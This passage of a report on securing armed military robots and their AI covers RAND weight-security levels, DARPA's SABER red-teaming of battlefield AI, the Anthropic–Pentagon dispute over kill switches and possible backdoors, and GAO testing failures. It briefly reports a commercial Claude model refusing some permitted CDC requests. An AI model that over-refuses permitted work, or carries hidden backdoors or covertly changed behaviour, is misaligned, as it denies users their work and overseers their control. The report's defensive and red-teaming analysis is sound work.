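The supplier's master copy deserves much stronger protection, because someone who reaches it may be able to steal models that never leave the supplier's premises. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) describes 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of security, each of which should probably stop a certain class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
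|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking group on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top state on one of its highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

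The third level is the first that has to withstand a hostile employee. The 38 routes include bribery, extortion and placing an agent among the job applicants. The report recommends insider-threat programmes and giving far fewer people access to the weights. If one employee in 10,000 would steal the weights, the chance that at least one person with access is a thief is nearly 10 per cent when 1,000 people have access and 0.2 per cent when 20 do. Government clearance checks would catch some candidates a company would miss, but many AI researchers are foreign citizens and could not easily get clearance.

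The fifth level was out of reach in 2024, and RAND expected companies to need help from national security agencies to achieve it. It would involve completely isolated networks, hardware that lets people use a model without being able to copy it, and physical limits on how much data can leave. If a building's only outgoing line carries 100 kilobytes a second, stealing a one-terabyte model over it would take 116 days. A 14-gigabyte robot model would take only 39 hours, so this defence suits the largest models best. The Security Level 5 Task Force, formed in 2025, has been working out what the level would require in practice.

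The RAND security levels concern theft of model weights. A company could keep its weights secret and still deliver a model with a backdoor if someone had poisoned the training data. A robot at the front also cannot meet the higher levels, because they assume a guarded building.

### SABER, a red team for battlefield AI

Most of these attacks were developed in laboratories. On a battlefield the light changes, dust covers signs and the robot keeps moving, so an attack that works in a laboratory may fail. It may also work better than expected, because soldiers have less time to notice it.

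DARPA wants to build a model red team, with its own tools and methods, that can test AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft under operational conditions. It published its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), on 12 March and gave research groups until 6 May to respond. According to the call, nobody has demonstrated the known attacks in such conditions, so the operational risks "remain largely unknown". The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that there was no well-developed way to assess the AI systems already in use. He was particularly interested in enemies who combine attacks on the AI with other kinds of attack.

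The test machines are an off-road vehicle from DARPA's RACER programme, with colour cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team must consider effects on several sensors. This is sensible because fooling one sensor may not be enough. If an attack fools the camera 80 per cent of the time and the laser scanner 10 per cent, the two failures are independent, and the vehicle acts only when both sensors agree, the attack succeeds about 8 per cent of the time.

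DARPA will also give the testers different amounts of information about the machines, to see how much inside knowledge helps them. The results would help armies decide how much effort to put into keeping a model secret. The HACMS helicopter tests did not answer this question, because the red team had every design document.

DARPA's SABER programme focuses on systems that could enter service within one to three years, so some may reach soldiers before the testers have finished. DARPA's description of the programme includes no results, and the most useful ones may well stay secret.

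### Who can update, restrict or switch off a model

A supplier's power over a model depends mainly on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Who can update it | Who can restrict it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's servers | Supplier, at any time | Supplier, through filters or training | Supplier |
| Army's computers, or a separate cloud for secret work | Army, by accepting a new version | Supplier, through training before delivery or by contract | Army or cloud company |
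| The robot itself | Maintainers, with a file from the supplier | Supplier, through training before delivery or by contract | Army, if it can reach the robot |

The supplier can shape the model before delivery in every row of the table, but can interfere with it while it is in use only in the first row. In 2026, two lawsuits between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned this distinction.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Their contracts barred using the models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to replace these limits with permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely. Hegseth accused the company of trying to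 "seize veto power" over military operations. In March 2026 he formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

#### The kill switch that nobody found

The Pentagon made its technical case in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

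The evidence did not support the first fear. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, sets out what Anthropic could do once it had delivered a model for military use:

- It could not access, alter or shut down the model.
- It could not see what users typed.
- It could not enforce the two limits by technical means, because they existed only in the contract.
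- It could not update the model piecemeal, because a new version has to replace the old one completely.

The Pentagon and the cloud companies tested each new version before approving it, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those tests. The government did not rebut this evidence. It backed away from the claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic.

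A supplier's standard limits can block some of a government user's requests even when nobody has switched anything off. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests because its limits were meant for the general public. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix this. An army that buys a commercial model could have the same problem at a more critical time.

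#### The next version

The appeals court in Washington took a different view on 25 September, under a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the judges voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. In response to the point about the kill switch, they wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

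Judge Gregory Katsas, one of the majority, had raised this at the hearing in May. He suggested that, even setting aside the real-time kill switch, the Pentagon would still face an unpredictable model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Katsas wrote in the opinion, quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform some national-security functions.

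The majority is right that a customer who needs a new model every few months depends on whoever trains it, and that tests can miss a well-hidden change. But every supplier of such models has this power, so replacing Anthropic with a competitor would leave the Pentagon just as dependent. Katsas's argument is strongest if the Pentagon has a particular reason to distrust Anthropic. The two courts disagreed about that as well. The Californian court found no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model, and held that the Pentagon had punished it for its criticism. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term.

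Anthropic argued that a saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms quietly and then tampered in secret. This is a good answer to the charge of sabotage but a weaker one to the majority, who said they had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" and held that the law does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at deception and wrote that it did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

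Henderson's distinction between disclosed and undisclosed limits is the more useful one for preventing overrides. A limit the buyer knew about when it installed the model is part of what it bought, but a supplier that adds the same limit to a new version without saying so has altered a military system without authority. Commanders can plan around a disclosed limit, though it can still lead to deaths if they have forgotten it by the time they need the model.

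#### The position in late 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Californian judgment set aside a separate designation under a narrower law, so it did not lift the exclusion that the appeals court upheld.

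On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products, including Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that officials expected to finish replacing Claude in classified work by October. So for at least six months, some of that work still depended on a supplier the Pentagon had declared a security risk. Anthropic could not have switched those models off, but if one had developed a serious fault, the Pentagon would have needed the company's help to train a replacement, or would have had to do without the model until another supplier's was ready.

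## Gaps left open in design, contracts and testing

Many safeguards have to be built into a weapon before it reaches a military unit. An army can change a password quickly, but it can't easily add a protected chip or a separate lock on the firing circuit to robots it has already bought. Whether the robots arrive with these protections depends on official rules, the contract with the supplier and testing before delivery.

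### What the rules ask for

The main US rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense rewrote in January 2023. It requires anti-tamper measures, cybersecurity and realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. If engineers change the software, testers must check that the safety features still work.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before they enter service. The reviewers check that the design, including its anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures, makes failures unlikely and limits the damage they can do. Some weapons could skip the review, such as a robot that shoots down incoming missiles over a base under an operator's supervision. A robot that patrols a road alone and chooses its own targets would need to go through it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive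 the review when there is an urgent military need, though lawyers must still examine the weapon.

The directive sets no minimum level of security. Designers of nuclear weapons must meet numerical limits on the risk of accidental detonation, but designers of armed robots must provide only what reviewers judge to be "appropriate" protection. Some flexibility is sensible, because a fixed standard would suit neither a cheap drone nor a long-range missile. But a reviewer under pressure to approve a weapon then has no fixed limit to cite.

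The international rule is weaker. In 2019 the countries that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that a country developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and false data, and the risk that terrorists will get hold of them. Another is that risk assessment should be part of design, development, testing and deployment. The United States, Russia and China all accepted the principles, but the principles are not binding, and a government can "consider" hacking without doing anything to prevent it.

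President Trump signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025 (Holland & Knight, 2025). Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09, and according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* the notice must describe the weapon, the reasons and the expected duration. Officials can still grant waivers, but they may be slower to do so if they have to explain them to Congress.

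The act also orders the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys, covering risks such as insiders, poisoned data, tampering and theft. The Institute for Law & AI highlights another provision, for a standard framework to assess the AI models the Pentagon already uses. These measures could fill gaps in the directive, which contains little on how to secure a trained model. But they order officials to write rules, which won't protect a weapon until they are included in its contract.

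The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 was not yet law when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December 2026. An early draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It also included an update of the policy on autonomous systems, which could change Directive 3000.09.

### Requirements without security

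In the United States, the most important requirements for a new weapon are its key performance parameters, such as a missile's range. Designers work towards them, and officials later use them to judge the programme. Until 2015, the Pentagon's main requirements policy did not require any parameter on surviving a cyber-attack, according to GAO's 2018 audit.

Many weapons therefore began without a high-level security requirement. When officials compared possible designs, they did not usually ask which would be easiest to attack. Some programme offices tried to avoid cyber tests, arguing that testers should not judge a weapon on security if nobody had required it.

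The Pentagon had received many warnings. In 1996, GAO reported that attackers had seized control of entire defence systems, including some that supported weapons. But for years the Pentagon concentrated on protecting office networks, and many of its staff did not believe that cybersecurity applied to weapons.

### What testers found between 2012 and 2017

GAO's auditors read reports on cyber tests of selected weapons from 2012 to 2017. They also interviewed testers, NSA officials and the staff of nine large weapons programmes. They chose these programmes deliberately, so the interviews may not be typical. The audit does not name any weapons, for secrecy. Most were in the late stages of development, and their programmes still had a chance to fix the flaws before soldiers received the weapons.

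Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational tests in those years had flaws that could have made a mission fail. In one case, two testers got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could see their screens, and a third showed users a message telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

The testers mostly used simple tools, because basic safeguards were missing:

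- Several weapons contained commercial software that still had its factory password, which anyone could look up online.
- One administrator's password was so weak that testers guessed it in nine seconds.
- One system gave each role its own permissions but did not encrypt its internal messages, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password.
- One weapon kept out remote intruders but not insiders or visitors who could touch the equipment.

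A test official told GAO that an enemy may spend months or years on an attack, so it hardly matters whether breaking a password takes hours or days. But a password broken in nine seconds is still evidence that nobody had taken the most basic precautions.

Operators rarely noticed the testers. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it did not try to hide. One warning system detected the intrusion, but it always showed red, so operators had learned to ignore it. When testers restarted another system to simulate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because it often crashed. Several weapons logged the intrusion, but nobody read the logs.

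Programmes did not always repair the flaws that testers found. One programme had fixed only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. Its officials had worked out a solution but never put it in place, and they blamed a contractor error. Another test team exploited ten flaws that earlier testers had reported. These are individual cases, so they do not establish how often programmes repair known flaws.

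#### Why officials discounted the results

Many programme officials told GAO that their weapons were secure, including some whose weapons had never had a cyber test. They pointed to lists of the safeguards they had installed, but an installed safeguard may not work, as happened in the system with separate roles and unencrypted passwords.

Other officials objected that the tests were unrealistic because the testers received design details and access that an enemy would not have. The NSA and the test organisations replied that an enemy has far more time and money, and that inside information helps a small team imitate a capable enemy.

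The officials have a point about a casual intruder's chances of success, but that is a poor reason to dismiss a flaw, because a foreign intelligence service may steal the design or recruit someone who knows it. Inside knowledge doesn't guarantee success either. The red team that attacked DARPA's rebuilt helicopter failed even though it had all the helicopter's design documents.

The tests probably undercounted the flaws, because most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. If testers had a 2 per cent chance of finding any given flaw on each working day, they would find roughly 10 per cent of the flaws in five days, or about 40 hours (1 − 0.98^5). An equally skilled enemy who worked for 200 days would find about 98 per cent.

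Some parts of the weapons were also off limits to the testers. One system used its contractor's company network, which they did not have permission to attack. The tests did not cover counterfeit parts and generally left out the small computers that control equipment such as engines.

GAO's audit is dated, and its oldest tests are now 14 years old. By the time it appeared, the Pentagon had issued or updated at least 15 policies and guides on securing weapons. But the new requirements applied mainly to new programmes, and large weapons programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver even a first capability. A weapon whose development began in 2013 without a security requirement could therefore have reached its first unit in 2025.

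### What the contracts left out

A requirement has no effect on a supplier until it is in the contract. Pentagon guidance had warned programmes of this ("if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it"), but when GAO examined five weapons programmes in 2021, it found that three had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. Some programmes added vague requirements later.

A useful contract needs a requirement, a standard for accepting or rejecting the work, and a way to check it. A contract for the hypothetical unit's 20 robots that asked only for "secure communications" would have none of these in a usable form. A better version might be:

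1. The robot must reject any order that lacks a valid message authentication code or repeats an earlier order.
2. The army will refuse delivery if a robot obeys even one of 10,000 false or repeated orders.
3. Army testers will choose five robots from the batch and send the orders themselves.

A robot could pass this test and still have a flaw that a clever intruder would find. But if the robot failed, the supplier would have to repair it before getting paid. If the contract didn't require the robot to pass, the supplier could charge extra for the repair or decline to do it.

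Five programmes are too few to show how common such omissions were. GAO also found improvement, as the programmes it examined had carried out or planned more cyber tests during development than earlier programmes had. But only the Air Force had detailed guidance for all its programmes on including security in contracts.

GAO recommended that the other services write their own guidance on security requirements in contracts. The Army did so in March 2022. The Navy told GAO in May 2026 that it would finish guidance for itself and the Marine Corps by the end of fiscal 2028, seven and a half years after the recommendation. Careful Navy contract writers can include security requirements without this guidance, but a small programme for an armed drone boat may not have anyone who knows which requirements to include.

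### Prototypes on the fast track

Before a weapon goes into production, the army usually buys a prototype. Many programmes now use the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route that skips some of the usual steps and aims to finish within five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports planned spending of at least $49 billion on the 23 most expensive programmes on this route.

Building prototypes quickly can improve security if testers attack them early, while they are still easy to change. The main danger is that a prototype without basic safeguards becomes the finished product. The Army's command prototype, for instance, was used in exercises without a log.

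Immature technology makes this more likely. GAO found that 18 of 40 programmes entered the fast route between 2018 and 2025 with technologies that were not ready. Immature technology is not necessarily insecure, and GAO was mainly concerned about delay. But engineers who are still trying to make a robot recognise vehicles will probably have little time left for its access rules. They will also keep changing the design, so testers may have to repeat security tests. GAO recommended that programmes either start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

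Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the fast route. DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand its oversight of these programmes.

### What the tests showed in 2025

In its report on fiscal 2025, published in March 2026, DOT&E judged 12 systems on survivability, which covers physical attack as well as cyber-attack. Six were survivable, two were partly survivable and four were not, mainly because of vulnerabilities to cyber-attack.

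| | Systems judged | Survivable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2016 to 2024 | 132 | 40 | 30% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 12 | 6 | 50% |

This looks like an improvement, but 12 systems are too few to be sure. If the true rate had stayed at 30 per cent, chance alone would produce six or more survivable systems out of 12 about one time in eight. The mix of weapons also changes from year to year.

DOT&E also noticed that its red teams were finding it harder to get into military networks and stay there. This is encouraging, but in the same passage DOT&E asks for more resources for the red teams. The trend could be due to better defences, overstretched testers or both, and the published report does not separate these explanations.

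Some tests could not support a firm conclusion. DOT&E considered the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. In some cases the tested version differed from the one soldiers would receive, or cyber testers could not access a network. In other cases the military had begun using a system before any operational test.

One example is the Navy's LRASM, an anti-ship missile that flies to a set point and then uses its own sensors to find a ship. It began as an accelerated programme to meet an urgent request from 2008. The Navy ran a first cyber test of the current version in May 2025 and expected to run the final one, in which testers act as an enemy, by the end of that year. DOT&E wanted the Navy to complete the operational tests to support the missile's "continued fielding", so the missile was already entering service. It is unclear from the public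 report whether the first cyber test found anything serious.

#### Testing uncrewed and AI-enabled weapons

Armed robots are especially hard to test realistically. DOT&E wants test ranges where several uncrewed systems can operate together safely, with radio frequencies set aside for them and instruments to record the effects. It also wants simulations that can include a robot's real hardware and software. Without such facilities, testers might attack one of 20 robots in a workshop and never learn whether an intruder could use it to reach the other 19.

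Methods for testing AI are still developing. DOT&E's cyber programme held three meetings in fiscal 2025 with the armed services, universities and others to review methods for assessing AI and the tools that red teams need to attack it. The office also reports that the military needs more people who understand software integration and data analysis to measure the risks of AI-enabled systems.

Test organisations are also possible targets. Someone who stole their test results would have a list of unfixed weaknesses. The Army has begun assessing its own test organisations, including their physical security and how staff respond to simulated phishing (deceptive messages sent by testers). DOT&E expects the Army to be the first armed service to do this.

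### Fewer people to oversee the tests

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to give lawmakers and the defence secretary an independent view of whether weapons work. The armed services carry out most of the tests, while DOT&E approves the plans, observes and reports. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work the law did not require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year and remove "redundant, non-essential" functions that slowed the delivery of weapons.

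The number of civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. The office later regained some of them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published in June, gives a breakdown by unit, although its figures for May 2025 add up to only 89 posts:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
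| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber unit had almost recovered its staffing by January 2026, which should help with testing against intruders. The land unit, which would presumably oversee an armed ground robot, had regained only one of the 15 posts it lost. A cyber specialist can find a flaw in a robot's radio, but judging what an enemy could do with it may take someone who understands ground combat.

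DOT&E also shortened its oversight list, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. Some of the 92 programmes were cancelled or merged, and others were judged to no longer need oversight, so not all of them lost a useful check. But the staff shrank faster than the list. By GAO's breakdown, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about three to nearly four. If the office started with 126 posts, the ratio rose from about two.

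Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well, and that weapons with undocumented shortcomings were now more likely to reach soldiers. Gaps in expertise had appeared in electronic warfare, which matters a great deal for robots that depend on a radio link. The office has just lost most of its posts, so its staff have an obvious interest in stressing the damage, but their longer lists of programmes support what they said.

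The rank of staff may matter as well as their number. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes GAO's finding that senior civilians had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes. Without them, a tester who wants to delay a general's weapon has less support. Staff also told GAO (2026) that the armed services might choose the fast route to avoid some tests. This was a concern about the future, and GAO's summary gives no case of it happening.

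The saving of $300 million a year is small beside the more than $2.4 trillion that the Pentagon plans to spend on its most expensive weapons. Saving 1 per cent of that sum would take 80 years. Hegseth was right that an office can do unnecessary work and that delay does harm, but the cuts would have to speed up deliveries considerably, or remove work of very little value, to justify losing so much independent scrutiny. DOT&E was still analysing its workload in June 2026, so the Pentagon had made the cuts before establishing how many people the work needed.

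### Fielding fast and fixing later

The best argument for deploying a new robot quickly is that soldiers must keep using the old one until it arrives, and the old one may be less secure. Soldiers also find faults that testers don't think of. And a design that takes 12 years to perfect may be out of date by the time it is finished, just as a signature key can become breakable before the weapon is retired.

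GAO's 2018 audit concluded that adding security late is harder and more expensive than designing it in, and DOT&E agrees that flaws are much cheaper to fix early. Neither claim includes a figure, and the difference in cost surely varies from flaw to flaw.

Suppose a protected chip costs $50 per robot if the factory fits it, and $2,000 if a technician has to replace the circuit board later. Leaving it out saves money only if the chance of needing it is below 2.5 per cent (50 ÷ 2,000), even without counting any harm from an attack in the meantime. An army that expects the enemy to capture some of its robots should therefore have the chip fitted at the factory.

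A software flaw, by contrast, may take engineers much the same work to correct before or after delivery, and a signed update can carry the correction to every robot. Correcting it after delivery is still worse, because engineers must repeat tests and an enemy can use the flaw in the meantime.

The cost of refitting also depends on the number of robots. At $2,000 each, refitting the hypothetical unit's 20 robots would cost $40,000, while refitting 5,000 would cost $10 million. An army can therefore learn from a small batch at modest cost if it waits for the results before ordering thousands.

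So speed and security conflict less than the argument suggests. An army could insist on a few things from the first prototype onwards:

- a protected chip and a separate key for each robot
- a lock on the firing circuit
- a log of orders and changes
- a secure way to replace keys and install updates.

It could then deliver a small number quickly and improve most of the software later. The plan depends on somebody making the improvements. The programme that had fixed one flaw in 20 already knew about the flaws, but nobody had made sure that the contractor fixed the others. The contract should therefore set deadlines for repairs and withhold payment for the next batch until testers have confirmed the repairs.

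Testers would need to join the programme early. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations about testing and engineering, including that the Pentagon require testers to help plan how it acquires a weapon. The Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. Early involvement takes more of the testers' time, which is hard to find with fewer of them in the office that oversees the work.

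### Do most flaws begin in design?

The evidence shows that testers find many flaws late. It does not show that most flaws begin in design. GAO's own examples probably began at several stages:

| What testers found | Where the weakness probably began |
|---|---|
| Unencrypted messages inside the weapon | Design |
| Factory password still in use | Installation |
| Password that testers guessed in nine seconds | Installation or daily use |
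| Nineteen of 20 known flaws not fixed | Management of repairs |
| Logs that nobody read | Procedures and training |

Some of these flaws could have more than one cause. The installer made a mistake by leaving the factory password unchanged, but this was also a failure of design, because the designer could have made the software refuse to start until someone changed the password. If design is defined broadly enough, almost every flaw begins there, so the claim that flaws begin in design is not very informative.

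Testers who examine a weapon before delivery can find only flaws that already exist. They can't find a faulty update issued three years later or a login that a unit will forget to cancel. So even if every flaw they reported came from design, most of the flaws over the weapon's lifetime might have other causes.

The missing requirements are better evidence that design is at fault. If nobody asks for encryption and three out of five contracts contain no security requirement, designers will probably leave protections out. This plausibly caused many of the flaws, but GAO did not compare the weapons that lacked requirements with similar ones that had good requirements from the start.

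Engineers could settle much of the question for software with little extra work. Programmers normally keep a history of every change to their code, so they could record when each flaw first appeared as well as when testers found it. If a flaw in a robot's login dated from the first prototype, the army would know to test earlier, but an earlier test could not have caught a flaw introduced by last month's update.

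## Gaps left open after deployment

A robot that passes every test on delivery can become insecure later, even if nobody changes its design. Gaps can open when soldiers load new keys and maps, move to other postings, lend equipment or postpone repairs.

### Installation and settings

The safeguard most likely to lapse during installation is the check that every protection is switched on. Installers want to see the robot move and respond, and it often does so more readily with its protections off.

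Suppose the maintainers in the hypothetical unit load new keys into its 20 robots, but a faulty connector prevents robot 12 from accepting one. They leave its factory key in place and set the control station to accept that key until a spare part arrives. Robot 12 then works normally, so nobody has a reason to think about it again, and anyone who has the factory key can send it orders.

Small error rates also add up. If a unit has 20 robots with ten security settings each, it has 200 settings to get right. A maintainer who sets each one correctly 99 per cent of the time will leave two wrong on average, and the chance that all 200 are right is only about 13 per cent (0.99^200). If a second maintainer catches nine mistakes in ten, the chance rises to about 82 per cent. The second maintainer should test what the robots do, for example by sending each one an order that uses the factory key.

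### Daily use

People tend to keep permissions they no longer need, because operators complain at once when they lack a permission but not when they have too many. Suppose the unit's 12 operators and six maintainers each stay for two years, so nine people leave every year. If the unit forgets to cancel one in ten of their accounts, after ten years it will have about nine leftover accounts, half as many as it has staff. Permissions that expire every six months would prevent this, but if the unit forgot to renew one, an operator could be locked out during an attack.

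People also work around rules that slow them down. In 2008 the head of US Strategic Command suspended the use of memory sticks and similar devices on Pentagon computers after they had helped spread a worm called agent.btz to hundreds of thousands of machines. The devices had carried the worm across "air gaps", the physical separation between protected networks and public ones. In 2010 the command allowed the devices again for essential work only.

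A year later many people were still connecting unauthorised devices, according to F. E. Warren Air Force Base's *Flash media possible cause of Predator Drone Virus* (2011). First-time offenders at the base had to retake an online course, and second-time offenders lost their accounts for 14 days. The Air Force had also started to record who connected a device, to which machine and when. Keeping these records probably does more good than the penalties, because it doesn't depend on anyone admitting what they did.

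### The malware at Creech

Creech Air Force Base in Nevada was an exception to the restrictions on removable drives. Its crews, who flew Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan and other war zones, used removable hard drives to load map updates and carry mission videos between computers. In September 2011 the Air Force found malware on the drives and on computers in the drones' ground control system. Wired's *Computer Virus Hits U.S. Drone Fleet* (2011) reported that the malware was suspected to have spread through the drives. Security specialists did not know whether somebody had introduced it deliberately.

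Technicians first followed removal instructions from the website of Kaspersky, a security company, but the malware kept coming back. They eventually had to erase and rebuild the control stations' internal hard drives. This work was still under way on 7 October, 22 days after the Air Force's date for the first detection. The Air Force issued a statement the following week but, according to Nextgov's *Air Force disputes drone virus reports* (2011), did not say whether the malware was gone, so the full removal time is unknown.

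The reports do not explain why the malware returned, but an infected drive can reinfect a clean computer. If a maintainer in the hypothetical unit cleaned both control stations but forgot the drive that carries maps between them, the next map update could reinfect them. The signature on the map would not prevent this, because it does not cover the other files on the drive.

Dark Reading's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011) reproduces the Air Force's statement. Wired had described the malware as a keylogger, which records everything a pilot types. The Air Force said the malware was a common program for stealing login details, more a nuisance than a threat, and not designed to send out data or damage files. The Air Force also said the infected ground system was separate from the system pilots use to fly the aircraft, and that control of the aircraft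 was "never in question".

No public evidence contradicts the Air Force on that last point, but its account of the clean-up is less convincing. It said its tools detect this type of malware as soon as it appears and stop it going further, whereas Wired's sources described repeated failures to remove it.

The accounts also differ on who knew first. According to the Air Force, its network defenders detected the malware on 15 September and told Creech. *Get Hacked, Don't Tell* (Shachtman, 2011) reported that officials at Creech had known about it for two weeks without telling the network defenders, who learned of it from Wired's website. *Air Force Network Administrators Learned About the Drone Virus from Wired Magazine* (Rozenshtein, 2011) repeated Wired's account, so it is not independent confirmation. If Shachtman is right, the base failed to report a problem it had noticed, much as Jack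 Teixeira's supervisors did.

### Maintenance and updates

A unit can put off updating a robot's software for months without noticing any difference, because the robot drives as well as before. A worn track, by contrast, soon stops the robot, so the unit repairs it.

In September 2026, Stanton, the DISA director and commander of the Pentagon's network defence, said the military had "postponed and deferred the sustainment and maintenance of our systems" for three decades (*Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'*, 2026). In his view, the military understands the readiness of a tank, an aircraft or a ship but has not treated its networks and data as weapons. He wants operators to stop putting off patches (updates that repair flaws) and new versions of operating systems. Stanton was talking about networks, but robots depend on them and have their own software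 that can go out of date.

Maintenance can also open a gap. Suppose a maintainer repairing a robot's camera switches the robot to a test mode that accepts unsigned software. The officer in charge needs the robot that night, so the maintainer hurries and forgets to switch the mode off, and the robot returns to service still accepting unsigned software. A safer design would lock the weapon while test mode is on and end test mode whenever the robot restarts.

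A unit may lose track of which robots have been updated. A maintainer who updates 17 robots while two are in the workshop and one is on loan may still record the job as done. The control station can detect this by checking the hashes of each robot's software. It could allow a week for the remaining three to be updated and then prevent anyone from arming them, although this would also penalise the unit if the supplier caused the delay.

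### Loans to allies

A unit that lends robots to another army has to give it some access, and may forget to revoke that access afterwards. Suppose a unit with 20 robots lends five to an ally for a three-month exercise. The quickest way to connect the ally's control station is to copy the whole list of keys, which covers all 20 robots. If nobody revokes those keys after the five robots are returned, the ally's station can still command the whole fleet. Even if the ally is trustworthy, an intruder on its network would have the same access.

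The unit should instead load temporary keys into the five robots and give the ally only those. When the robots return, maintainers should replace the keys and check the software as if an enemy had held the robots. An ally might find this insulting, so it is better to write the procedure into the loan agreement than to raise it afterwards.

The agreement should also settle who may stop the robots. The borrowing ally would not want the lender to be able to switch them off during a battle. A shutdown by the lender is an authorised order if the agreement allows it and an unauthorised override if not, even though the lender owns the robots.

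### Loss and disposal

A unit may be slow to cancel a missing robot's keys. If a robot stops responding during a battle, the operators will often assume it has been destroyed, and they have more urgent things to do than update the key list. But the enemy may have captured it. Cancelling its key at once does little harm, because a maintainer can load a new one in about five minutes if the robot turns up.

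When a unit disposes of a robot, it is most likely to forget to erase the stored data. The unit no longer needs the robot, and the people who take it away may see it as scrap metal, but its storage could still contain maps, logs and a working copy of the AI model. If the robot has encrypted everything since its first day, destroying one key in its protected chip makes the data unreadable. The unit also has to erase data from the control stations, each of which holds keys to ten robots, and from the laptops and removable drives that maintainers used.

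### Who is responsible in service

Several organisations look after a robot in service, and each may assume that another is dealing with a flaw. In the hypothetical unit, the supplier might send a patch and consider its work finished. Headquarters might then wait for the maintainers to report that the patch works, while the maintainers wait for headquarters to approve it, and the robots would keep the flaw.

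GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (June 2026) summarises a classified report from March 2025 on the US Navy's uncrewed boats, submarines and similar systems. Officials told GAO that a lack of formal responsibilities was causing inefficiency and confusion. Responsibility was split between organisations for different kinds of vessel, and senior leaders kept changing priorities. GAO recommended that the Navy manage these systems as one group, adopt a plan for developing them in short cycles, and define who is responsible for what. The Navy agreed in March 2025 and has taken some steps, but all three recommendations were still open 15 months later.

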